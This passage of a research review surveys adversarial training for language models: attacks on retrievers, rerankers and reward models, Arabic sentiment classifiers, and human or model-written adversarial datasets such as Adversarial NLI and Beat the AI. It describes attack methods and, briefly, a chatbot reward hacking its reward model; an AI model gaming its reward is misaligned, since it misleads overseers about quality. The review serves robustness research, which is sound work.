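Training the retriever on insertions did little to protect it against edits, and training the reranker on them made it slightly easier to fool. In reward models, however, insertion training raised the number of simple edits needed to fool the model from 97.9 to 163, and the number of language-model swaps from 48.6 to 73.5. Both increases were larger than those from training on perturbed embeddings.

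Tamber and colleagues also trained each model at three strengths to check whether stronger training was associated with better protection. For reward models, the correlation between the strength of insertion training and the number of edits needed ranged from 0.43 to 0.64, depending on the kind of edit. It ranged from 0.07 to 0.15 for retrievers and from −0.20 to 0.03 for rerankers.

They don't explain why reward models differ. Perhaps a model that judges response quality can learn a general rule that damaging a text never improves it, while a reranker mostly detects signs that the passage matches the query. But the reward model was also the largest of the three, and its insertion training didn't include queries, so the cause can't be identified from this experiment.

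Even the best protection mostly delayed the attacks. Language-model swaps still succeeded in more than 90% of cases after every kind of training.

Tamber and colleagues also tested the combined training against reward hacking, an attack that nobody had designed. A chatbot trained to earn high scores from a reward model tends to find responses that score well without being good, so it in effect attacks the reward model throughout its training. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with an ordinary reward model and with reward models that had received the combined training. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then compared the chatbots' responses. Chatbots trained with the more robust reward models won about 46% of comparisons and lost between 39% and 43%, with the rest tied.

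This advantage is small but statistically significant. It probably doesn't come only from the reward models being better in general, because the most strongly trained version had a higher loss on ordinary data than the ordinary reward model, yet still produced a better chatbot.

### Arabic sentiment models

In *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026) tested five models that classify posts as positive or negative. They used six attacks, including adding diacritics (marks that usually indicate vowels), replacing letters with similar-looking ones and paraphrasing the whole sentence. The table shows percentage accuracy under each attack before and after adversarial training.

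| Attack | AraBERT | MARBERT | CaMeLBERT | mBERT | XLM-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added diacritics | 2 → 23 | 94 → 96 | 15 → 30 | 45 → 56 | 65 → 73 |
| Similar-looking letters | 0 → 21 | 86 → 90 | 17 → 34 | 48 → 57 | 73 → 79 |
| Dialect spellings | 91 → 93 | 97 → 99 | 64 → 78 | 65 → 80 | 80 → 88 |
| Synonyms from a language model | 81 → 87 | 60 → 84 | 71 → 86 | 48 → 71 | 50 → 78 |
| Replaced conjunctions | 36 → 49 | 98 → 99 | 74 → 81 | 83 → 86 | 55 → 76 |
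| Paraphrase | 14 → 52 | 14 → 62 | 22 → 67 | 28 → 61 | 11 → 48 |

Every model improved against every attack, but this isn't evidence of transfer because Alajmi and colleagues don't list the attacks they used in training or describe holding any out. If they trained on all six, the whole table is level 1, and the most notable result is how little the training helped AraBERT against added diacritics and similar-looking letters.

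The large gains on paraphrases also brought the trained models to only 48% to 67%, when guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%. Their earlier scores of 11% to 28% were far worse than guessing, which suggests that the paraphrases systematically pushed the models towards the wrong answer. Some paraphrases may have changed the sentiment, since a summarization model wrote them and could have dropped important words.

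### Did the data lack such cases, or did the model learn a pattern?

Training on attacked examples can help a model resist an attack by supplying a kind of text its original training data lacked, or by teaching it a pattern peculiar to that attack, which is useless elsewhere. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) proposed investigating this by taking a trained model, training it further on a small number of attacked examples, and then testing it on both ordinary data and new attacked examples.

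| Score on ordinary data | Score under attack | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stays about the same | Rises to nearly the ordinary score | The original data lacked such cases |
| Stays about the same | Stays low | This type of model can't easily handle such cases |
| Falls | Rises or stays low | The attacked examples conflict with the original data, perhaps because they contain a misleading pattern |

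They applied the method to two entailment models, ESIM and DAM, both trained on MultiNLI. One attack adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis, which keeps its meaning but reduces the word overlap with the premise that models rely on. Another adds "and false is not true", which contains a negation that models associate with contradiction. After training on only 100 attacked examples, ESIM closed over 90% of the gap between its ordinary score and its score under either attack, and its ordinary score stayed high.

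Training on misspelled words barely helped, even when ESIM also processed words letter by letter. This suggests that the model has a weakness beyond how it represents words.

The third result came from a test of numerical reasoning. ESIM closed the whole gap after training on 100 examples, but its accuracy on ordinary data fell substantially. The model is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from so few examples, but the test set contained simple patterns that it could have learned instead. About 35% of the hypotheses included "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those had the label "neutral". Three rules of this kind were enough to score over 80%.

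The third result also comes from tests with Jia and Liang's distractors. After training on 400 examples, BiDAF closed over 60% of the gap, but its score on ordinary questions fell by 7%. Liu and colleagues attribute the gain to a shortcut that Jia and Liang had found, in which the model ignores the last sentence. This would lower its score on ordinary passages that have the answer in that sentence.

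However, a model whose score on ordinary data stays stable may still have learned only a pattern in the attack. It could learn to disregard the exact words "and true is true", which almost never occur in ordinary text, without getting any better at handling irrelevant additions. The same problem can arise when training mixes attacked examples with ordinary ones, as in Jia and Liang's experiment, where BiDAF's score on ordinary questions barely fell.

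Inoculation is therefore better at revealing conflicts between two datasets than at showing what a model has learned. A fall in the ordinary score is a warning sign, but if the score is stable, the model should be tested again on a changed version of the attack. For example, a model that has learned to handle irrelevant additions in general should also cope when they are worded differently.

Later studies found similar conflicts. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) trained RoBERTa on 100 to 300 altered examples of entailment from tables. Accuracy improved on hypotheses whose correct label had changed but fell on the original tests. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) notes that models may overfit to peculiarities of the attacked examples, and looks for ways to improve the method for question answering.

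### What makes transfer likelier?

Transfer seems to depend on whether two attacks exploit the same weakness. In experiments by Tamber and colleagues, simple edits and language-model swaps produce very different text, but both make many small changes that gradually raise a score. Training on simple edits increased the number of language-model swaps needed to fool the reranker from 87.6 to 115. The same training didn't help against an inserted sentence, which leaves the original words unchanged.

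Results for chat models fit this explanation. Training on perturbed embeddings protected the models against random variations and appended strings, but not against requests in entirely new wording.

Training on one attack can make another more successful when the two require opposite responses. Models trained with SAFER to keep their answer after a synonym swap also kept it more often after an antonym swap, when it should have changed.

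Training on a variety of attacks also helps, mainly because it leaves fewer attacks unseen. Tamber and colleagues' combined training worked well against both edits and insertions because it included both. Language-model swaps are a better test of whether variety improves transfer, since the combined training didn't include them. They belong to the same family as gradient swaps but use a different procedure, so this test is level 3. For the reward model, the search needed 83.1 steps after combined training and 76.2 after the best single method. For the reranker, the figures were almost identical, at 116 and 115.

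Training on several kinds of attack can also reduce protection against a particular one. The reranker trained only on gradient swaps withstood an average of 178 of them, compared with 151 after the combined training. On ordinary tasks, the combined training slightly improved the average performance of the retriever and reranker and slightly reduced that of the reward model.

Variety within one attack matters too. Wang and Bansal made BiDAF much more robust by placing distractors at random positions, which prevented the model from learning where they would appear.

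### Tests that overstate transfer

The most common mistake in testing is to reuse adversarial examples made for an older model. Suppose an attacker can edit a sentence in ten ways, and three of the edits fool the original model. Training fixes those three errors but makes the model fail on another edit. If researchers test only the three old edits, the new model looks robust, but an attacker who searches again will still succeed.

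Yoo and Qi ran a test of this kind, using 1,000 adversarial examples that had fooled an ordinary BERT model, whose accuracy on them was therefore zero. A model trained with A2T got over 70% of them right on two of the datasets. But almost any other model would also score above zero, because the examples were chosen for fooling one particular model. Testing a second ordinary BERT, trained from a different random starting point, would have shown how much of the improvement came from adversarial training. Yoo and Qi's main results don't have this problem, because they ran the attacks again on each trained model.

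Salman and colleagues also tested their retrained models on examples they had generated earlier. This may matter little for attacks that make random changes, but for attacks that search for the most harmful change, the results can't show what would happen if a spammer adapted to the new filter.

A new search can still miss weaknesses if it is too short. Tamber and colleagues compared their full search with a shorter one that considered 64 edited versions per step for up to 128 steps, which is at most 8,192 versions, a sixteenth as many as the full search. The shorter search made the benefit of adversarial training look much larger, because many attacks on the trained model ran out of steps before they succeeded. The number of steps can therefore be more informative than the success rate.

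An attacker with a limited number of attempts may never make hundreds of edits, and a person would immediately notice the resulting gibberish. A model that takes 270 steps to fool instead of 122 may therefore be meaningfully safer against such an attacker, even if both models eventually fail.

Testing on a slightly changed version of the training attack, such as Welbl and colleagues' swaps with new names, can also make transfer look better than it is. Such a test is most useful when a model fails it, as BiDAF did on AddSentMod, because a good score would not have shown whether BiDAF could resist distractors written in another way.

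A high score on a held-out attack should be compared with the scores of two other models. A model with only ordinary training shows how much protection already existed, and a model trained directly on the held-out attack shows how much was possible. Salman and colleagues reported both, and their results show that ordinary training left almost no room for improvement on most of their same-class attacks.

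## Do attacks written by people teach more than generated ones?

A rule or a search makes the same kind of change every time, so a model can learn to recognize it, whereas a person can try a new trick when one stops working. Training on human-written attacks makes models much better at withstanding other such attacks, but it doesn't reliably help on ordinary questions from other sources. In reading comprehension, the largest gains came from adding questions from a generator trained on human attacks.

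### Writing examples until the model fails

In adversarial data collection, people write examples while a model tries to answer them, and the aim is to make the model fail. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, built an entailment dataset this way:

1. A writer receives a premise and one of the three labels, and writes a hypothesis that fits the label.
2. The model predicts the label, and the writer sees how probable it finds each one. If the prediction is right, the writer tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones.
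3. If the prediction is wrong, two other people check the label. A third person joins if they disagree.
4. The researchers add the new examples to the training data, train a new model and begin the next round.

One premise describes a crowd chanting the name of a goose that had run onto a rugby field. The premise entails that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name, but the model labeled this hypothesis neutral.

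| Round | Model to fool | Source of premises | Training examples | Confirmed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT Large | Wikipedia | 16,946 | 18.3% |
| 2 | RoBERTa | Wikipedia | 45,460 | 8.1% |
| 3 | RoBERTa | Wikipedia, news, fiction and others | 100,459 | 8.6% |

The last column gives the share of attempts that fooled the model and passed the check. The test sets contain only these attempts, with 1,000 in each of the first two rounds and 1,200 in the third. The training sets also include failed attempts, whose labels nobody checked.

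The fall in errors after round 1 can't all be due to adversarial training, because RoBERTa also replaced the weaker BERT. The type of model stayed the same between rounds 2 and 3, and the error rate on Wikipedia premises fell only from 8.1% to 6.9%.

### What the three rounds taught

The table shows BERT's accuracy as Nie and colleagues added each round to its training data. Guessing would give about 33% on the adversarial tests. The zero is by design, because the round 1 test contains only examples that had fooled this model.

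| Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MultiNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 91.3 | 86.7 |
| With round 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 | 91.3 | 86.3 |
| With rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 | 90.9 | 86.3 |
| With all three rounds | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 | 90.9 | 85.6 |

Training on examples from one round helped mainly with tests from that round or an earlier one. Training on round 1 raised accuracy on round 2 by only 3.7 points, and training on both rounds raised accuracy on round 3 only to the level of guessing. People trying to fool a newer model apparently found weaknesses that the earlier examples hadn't covered.

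The effect on ordinary data was small. BERT lost about one point on MultiNLI, while RoBERTa's scores hardly changed. Nie and colleagues also replaced part of RoBERTa's ordinary training data with the same amount of adversarial data, which changed its accuracy on SNLI and MultiNLI by at most half a point.

RoBERTa may not have learned much about comparing premises with hypotheses in the later rounds of Adversarial NLI. Trained on all the data, it scored 48.9% on round 2 and 44.4% on round 3. A version that saw only the hypotheses did nearly as well, scoring 46.3% and 42.8%. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the tests, which people had written to defeat RoBERTa. They point out that RoBERTa trained on Adversarial NLI alone scored 86.3% on MultiNLI, so the examples do teach the task.

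On separate tests for specific weaknesses, adding Adversarial NLI raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 62.1% to 80.6% on numerical reasoning and from 81.6% to 85.9% on antonyms. The numerical gain makes sense, because over 30% of the Adversarial NLI examples that analysts inspected from the first two rounds involved numbers or quantities. Nie and colleagues say the dataset was also particularly useful for negation and word overlap, but their table doesn't support this for RoBERTa, whose accuracy went from 61.9% to 62.2% on negation and from 67.9% to 67.4% on word overlap.

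### Questions that beat three reading models

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to SQuAD passages. Writers asked a question, marked the answer in the passage and kept trying until the model's answer had an F1 score of 40 or less. The researchers made three separate collections rather than successive rounds, one each against BiDAF, BERT Large and RoBERTa Large. Each collection has 10,000 training, 1,000 validation and 1,000 test questions. Writers beat BiDAF in 59.4% of attempts, BERT in 47.1% and RoBERTa in 44.0%.

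Three other people then tried each validation and test question, and the researchers discarded the question if none of them gave the expected answer. The remaining questions were still hard for people, who scored an F1 of 78.5 on the BiDAF set, 76.9 on the BERT set and 73.7 on the RoBERTa set.

The next table shows F1 for RoBERTa after training on 10,000 questions from one source. DROP's questions often require arithmetic and were also written to make BiDAF fail. Natural Questions had no model in the loop.

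| Training questions | SQuAD | BiDAF set | BERT set | RoBERTa set | DROP | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 39.4 | 62.8 |
| Fooled BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 | 55.4 | 66.9 |
| Fooled BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 | 52.6 | 63.6 |
| Fooled RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 | 51.2 | 61.6 |

Training on questions that had fooled BiDAF, the oldest model, gave the best results on four of the six tests. On test questions that RoBERTa had failed, it worked almost as well as training on questions collected to fool RoBERTa. So a dataset can stay useful for training after the model it targeted has become obsolete.

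Training only on questions that had fooled a stronger model lowered the score on SQuAD, probably because those questions are less like ordinary ones. Mixing them with all of SQuAD avoided the drop. When the questions that had fooled RoBERTa were added to SQuAD, RoBERTa's F1 rose from 26.7 to 45.9 on questions from that collection and stayed at about 86 on SQuAD.

Bartolo and colleagues also ran the control that Yoo and Qi's test on old adversarial examples lacked. The RoBERTa model that writers had fooled scored an F1 of 5.9 on its own test set, while new copies trained on the same SQuAD data from different random starting points averaged 26.7. About half of the apparent rise from 5.9 to 45.9 therefore did not come from adversarial training.

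The SQuAD questions in the comparison came from other writers, who worked years earlier under different instructions, so differences between the writers could explain some of the results.

### Later models on these tests

*Lost in Inference* (2024) says that evaluations of large language models rarely include entailment tests, and that GPT-3 was the only big release that came with a score on one. It overlooks at least PaLM 2, since HyperAI's list of published results, *Natural Language Inference On Anli Test*, includes scores from that model's technical report.

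GPT-3's smaller versions did no better than guessing on Adversarial NLI. On round 3, the largest closed almost half the gap between guessing and the best system of the time, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). HyperAI lists scores of 73.1%, 63.4% and 67.1% on the three rounds for PaLM 2, and 81.8%, 72.5% and 74.8% for T5-3B, a much smaller model that used written explanations. Both are well ahead of RoBERTa on rounds 2 and 3, but PaLM 2 is slightly below RoBERTa's 73.8% on round 1. PaLM 2 and T5-3B are now several generations old. Researchers still use the test, and *The ROI of Small Examples* (2026) includes round 3 in a study of how long the worked examples in a prompt should be.

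### Assigning writers at random

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) controlled for differences between writers by randomly assigning 741 question writers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA (a similar pretrained model), and the third wrote questions without a model.

Every group saw the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, and wrote five questions per passage. The groups received nearly identical instructions and the same base pay of $0.75 per passage. Writers in the two adversarial groups earned another $0.15 for each question that fooled the model, so fooling it with all five doubled their pay for that passage. The bonus is part of what the study tested, since adversarial collection depends on giving people a reason to look for failures.

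Kaushik and colleagues also matched the training sets passage by passage. If three of the five questions on a passage had fooled BERT, the first set received those three, the second received three chosen at random from the same five, and the third received three written by the group without a model. Each set had about 11,300 training questions. They made sets for ELECTRA in the same way, then trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on every set, with ten runs each.

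They tested the models on the three *Beat the AI* sets and on twelve other reading datasets with different sources and styles. The table shows the average percentage of exactly correct answers on each group of tests, for models trained on the sets collected with BERT. "Attempts" are the randomly chosen adversarial questions, and "successes" are those that fooled BERT.

| Model | Adversarial tests, ordinary questions | Adversarial tests, attempts | Adversarial tests, successes | Other tests, ordinary questions | Other tests, attempts | Other tests, successes |
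|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 17.7 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 33.2 | 30.2 | 23.4 |
| RoBERTa | 24.3 | 33.5 | 32.8 | 43.9 | 42.6 | 38.0 |
| ELECTRA | 20.6 | 24.0 | 20.6 | 35.9 | 34.5 | 29.5 |

Training on attempts raised results on the adversarial tests by 2 to 9 points and lowered them on the other tests by 1 to 3. Training only on successes was much worse, lowering results on the other tests by 6 to 10 points. The average over the twelve datasets slightly understates the decline on questions written without a model, because it includes DROP, on which adversarial training often helped.

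One reason for this drawback is that writers learned to avoid the kinds of questions the model answered well. Of the 1,130 validation questions in each set, 148 began with "when" in the set written without a model, compared with 103 in the set of attempts and 50 in the set of successes. Training on the successes therefore gives a model few examples of questions about dates.

Wrong answers in the training data may also explain why training on successes did worse than training on attempts. If a writer marks the wrong span, a model that answers correctly looks as if it has failed, so choosing only successes raises the share of these mistakes. Kaushik and colleagues had other workers check only about 20% of the questions. Nie and colleagues found that examples that fooled the model were much more useful for training once people had confirmed their labels, which fits this explanation.

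The trade-off looks better when the new questions supplement existing data instead of replacing it. Kaushik and colleagues added each set to 23,100 ordinary questions. For RoBERTa, adding attempts to fool a model instead of new ordinary questions raised the average on the adversarial tests from 28.7% to 37.0% and lowered it on the other tests only from 47.7% to 47.0%. Someone who expects hostile users might accept that, but the results give no reason to expect better performance on naturally different data, which the method was meant to provide.

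### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Kaushik and colleagues used a fixed model and a single round of collection. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when collection continues for much longer. To make that affordable, they used only ten paragraphs as premises and two labels, entailed or not. They ran 20 rounds in each of three conditions. Writers worked with no model, with a fixed RoBERTa model, or with one they retrained after every round.

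Each condition produced 11,000 hypotheses, and between 6,911 and 7,684 of them passed a check by at least three other people. For the test, eight researchers wrote 1,000 hypotheses about the same ten paragraphs without a model in the loop.

For the first four rounds, ordinary examples produced the best models. Their benefit then levelled off, while adversarial examples continued to help. After 20 rounds, the model trained on examples written against the retrained model reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for people. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary examples, which implies an accuracy of about 79% for the latter. The model trained on examples written against the fixed model scored between the two.

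The adversarial hypotheses were longer and more varied, and they contained fewer clues to their labels. A classifier given only the hypotheses predicted 75.4% of the labels correctly in the ordinary data and 69.7% in the data written to fool the retrained model. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but by the end a few of them were as useful for training as many ordinary ones.

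These results partly agree with those of Kaushik and colleagues. In both studies, a small amount of adversarial data was no better than ordinary data on tests written without a model. But Wallace and colleagues covered each passage far more thoroughly, ending up with about 700 examples per paragraph, compared with about three per passage for Kaushik and colleagues. After writing several hundred ordinary examples about one paragraph, writers have presumably covered most of the obvious points, and having to fool a model pushes them to find others.

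More importantly, the gain was on new hypotheses about paragraphs from the training data. When Wallace and colleagues tested the final models on HANS and part of MultiNLI, all three scored about the same as each other and as the model before this training. So twenty rounds didn't produce the broader robustness that Kaushik and colleagues had looked for either. It might still appear with twenty rounds on thousands of passages, but that experiment would be very expensive.

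### A generator that learns from human attacks

Generating questions automatically is one way to reduce the expense. In *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) trained BART, a language model, to imitate the questions from *Beat the AI*. Another model picks likely answers from a Wikipedia passage, and BART writes a question for each. For a passage about *Doctor Who*, a version trained on SQuAD generated a question about who portrayed the Master in a certain episode, while a version trained on the human-written attacks generated one about which of two actors played the Master first.

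Some generated questions don't match their intended answer, so six reading models answer each one. If at least five give the intended answer, the question stays as it is. Otherwise, if at least two give the same answer, that becomes the new label, and if no two do, the researchers discard the question. This filter favors questions that existing models can already answer, which is odd for adversarial data, but it improved the results considerably.

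BART generated more useful training questions when it had learned from attacks. A RoBERTa model trained on BART's questions had an F1 of 32.3 on the BERT set when BART had learned from 10,000 SQuAD questions, and 43.8 when BART had learned from 10,000 questions that fooled BiDAF. Both versions of BART generated the same number of questions, without filtering.

Human questions still taught more per example. Adding 30,000 of them to SQuAD gave F1 scores of 72.2, 65.3 and 54.2 on the BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa sets. Training on about 381,000 filtered questions from the generator alone gave 70.0, 58.7 and 45.9. However, this comparison favors the human questions because the test questions came from the same collection.

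The two sources worked best together. The next table shows F1 for RoBERTa, with each row adding to the training data in the row above. The last column shows the average share of questions each trained model got wrong when new writers attacked it, counting only errors that an expert confirmed.

| Training data | BiDAF set | BERT set | RoBERTa set | Fooled by new writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 64.2 | 43.3 | 26.4 | 20.7% |
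| With human attacks | 73.9 | 64.8 | 53.1 | 17.6% |
| With 315,000 generated questions | 76.0 | 68.3 | 58.0 | 8.8% |
| With 1.5 million more | 76.2 | 68.9 | 57.8 | 12.3% |

The last column is the best test in this group of studies because people could adapt their attacks to the model. The researchers assigned writers to models at random, hid which model they faced and paid a bonus for each confirmed error. By this measure, training on human attacks helped surprisingly little, lowering new writers' success rate by only 3.1 points. It had doubled F1 on the RoBERTa set, but that fixed set of old attacks made the model look much safer than it was.

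Adding the generated questions then halved the success rate, although F1 on the fixed sets rose by only 2 to 5 points. Quantity can't be the whole reason, because adding another 1.5 million questions brought no further improvement and may have made the model easier to fool. Those extra questions came from passages outside SQuAD, so their source may have mattered too.

Unlike the human attacks in the randomized study, the generated questions also helped on most of the data that differed naturally from the training set. Bartolo and colleagues report gains on nine of the same twelve reading datasets, the largest being 8.8 points of F1 on SearchQA. They compared against a model already trained on the human attacks, so the experiment doesn't show how much ordinary generated questions would have helped.

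### Language models as the writers

Current language models can carry out the whole procedure, as they did in Kazoom and colleagues' entailment experiments. Language models also checked the labels in those experiments, so any mistake the models shared could have entered the training data.

Other recent work aims to make better attacks. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) describes two systems that use language models to alter text while keeping it natural and preserving its meaning. The altered text also fools models that weren't used in the attack, so it exploits weaknesses that aren't specific to one model. The attacker in *RL-ATTACK*, by Chen and colleagues, learns from the target model's responses. In tests on models that generate answers, it beat a strong search-based attack in four of six settings.

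A more successful attack doesn't necessarily make better training data. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview that covers both trained attackers and word substitutions, describes adversarial training as making models robust to the types of attack used in training. Kaushik and colleagues' experiment could be extended to test whether language models write better training questions than people. A language model would write the same number of questions about the same passages as the human writers, and new human attackers would then try to fool each trained model.
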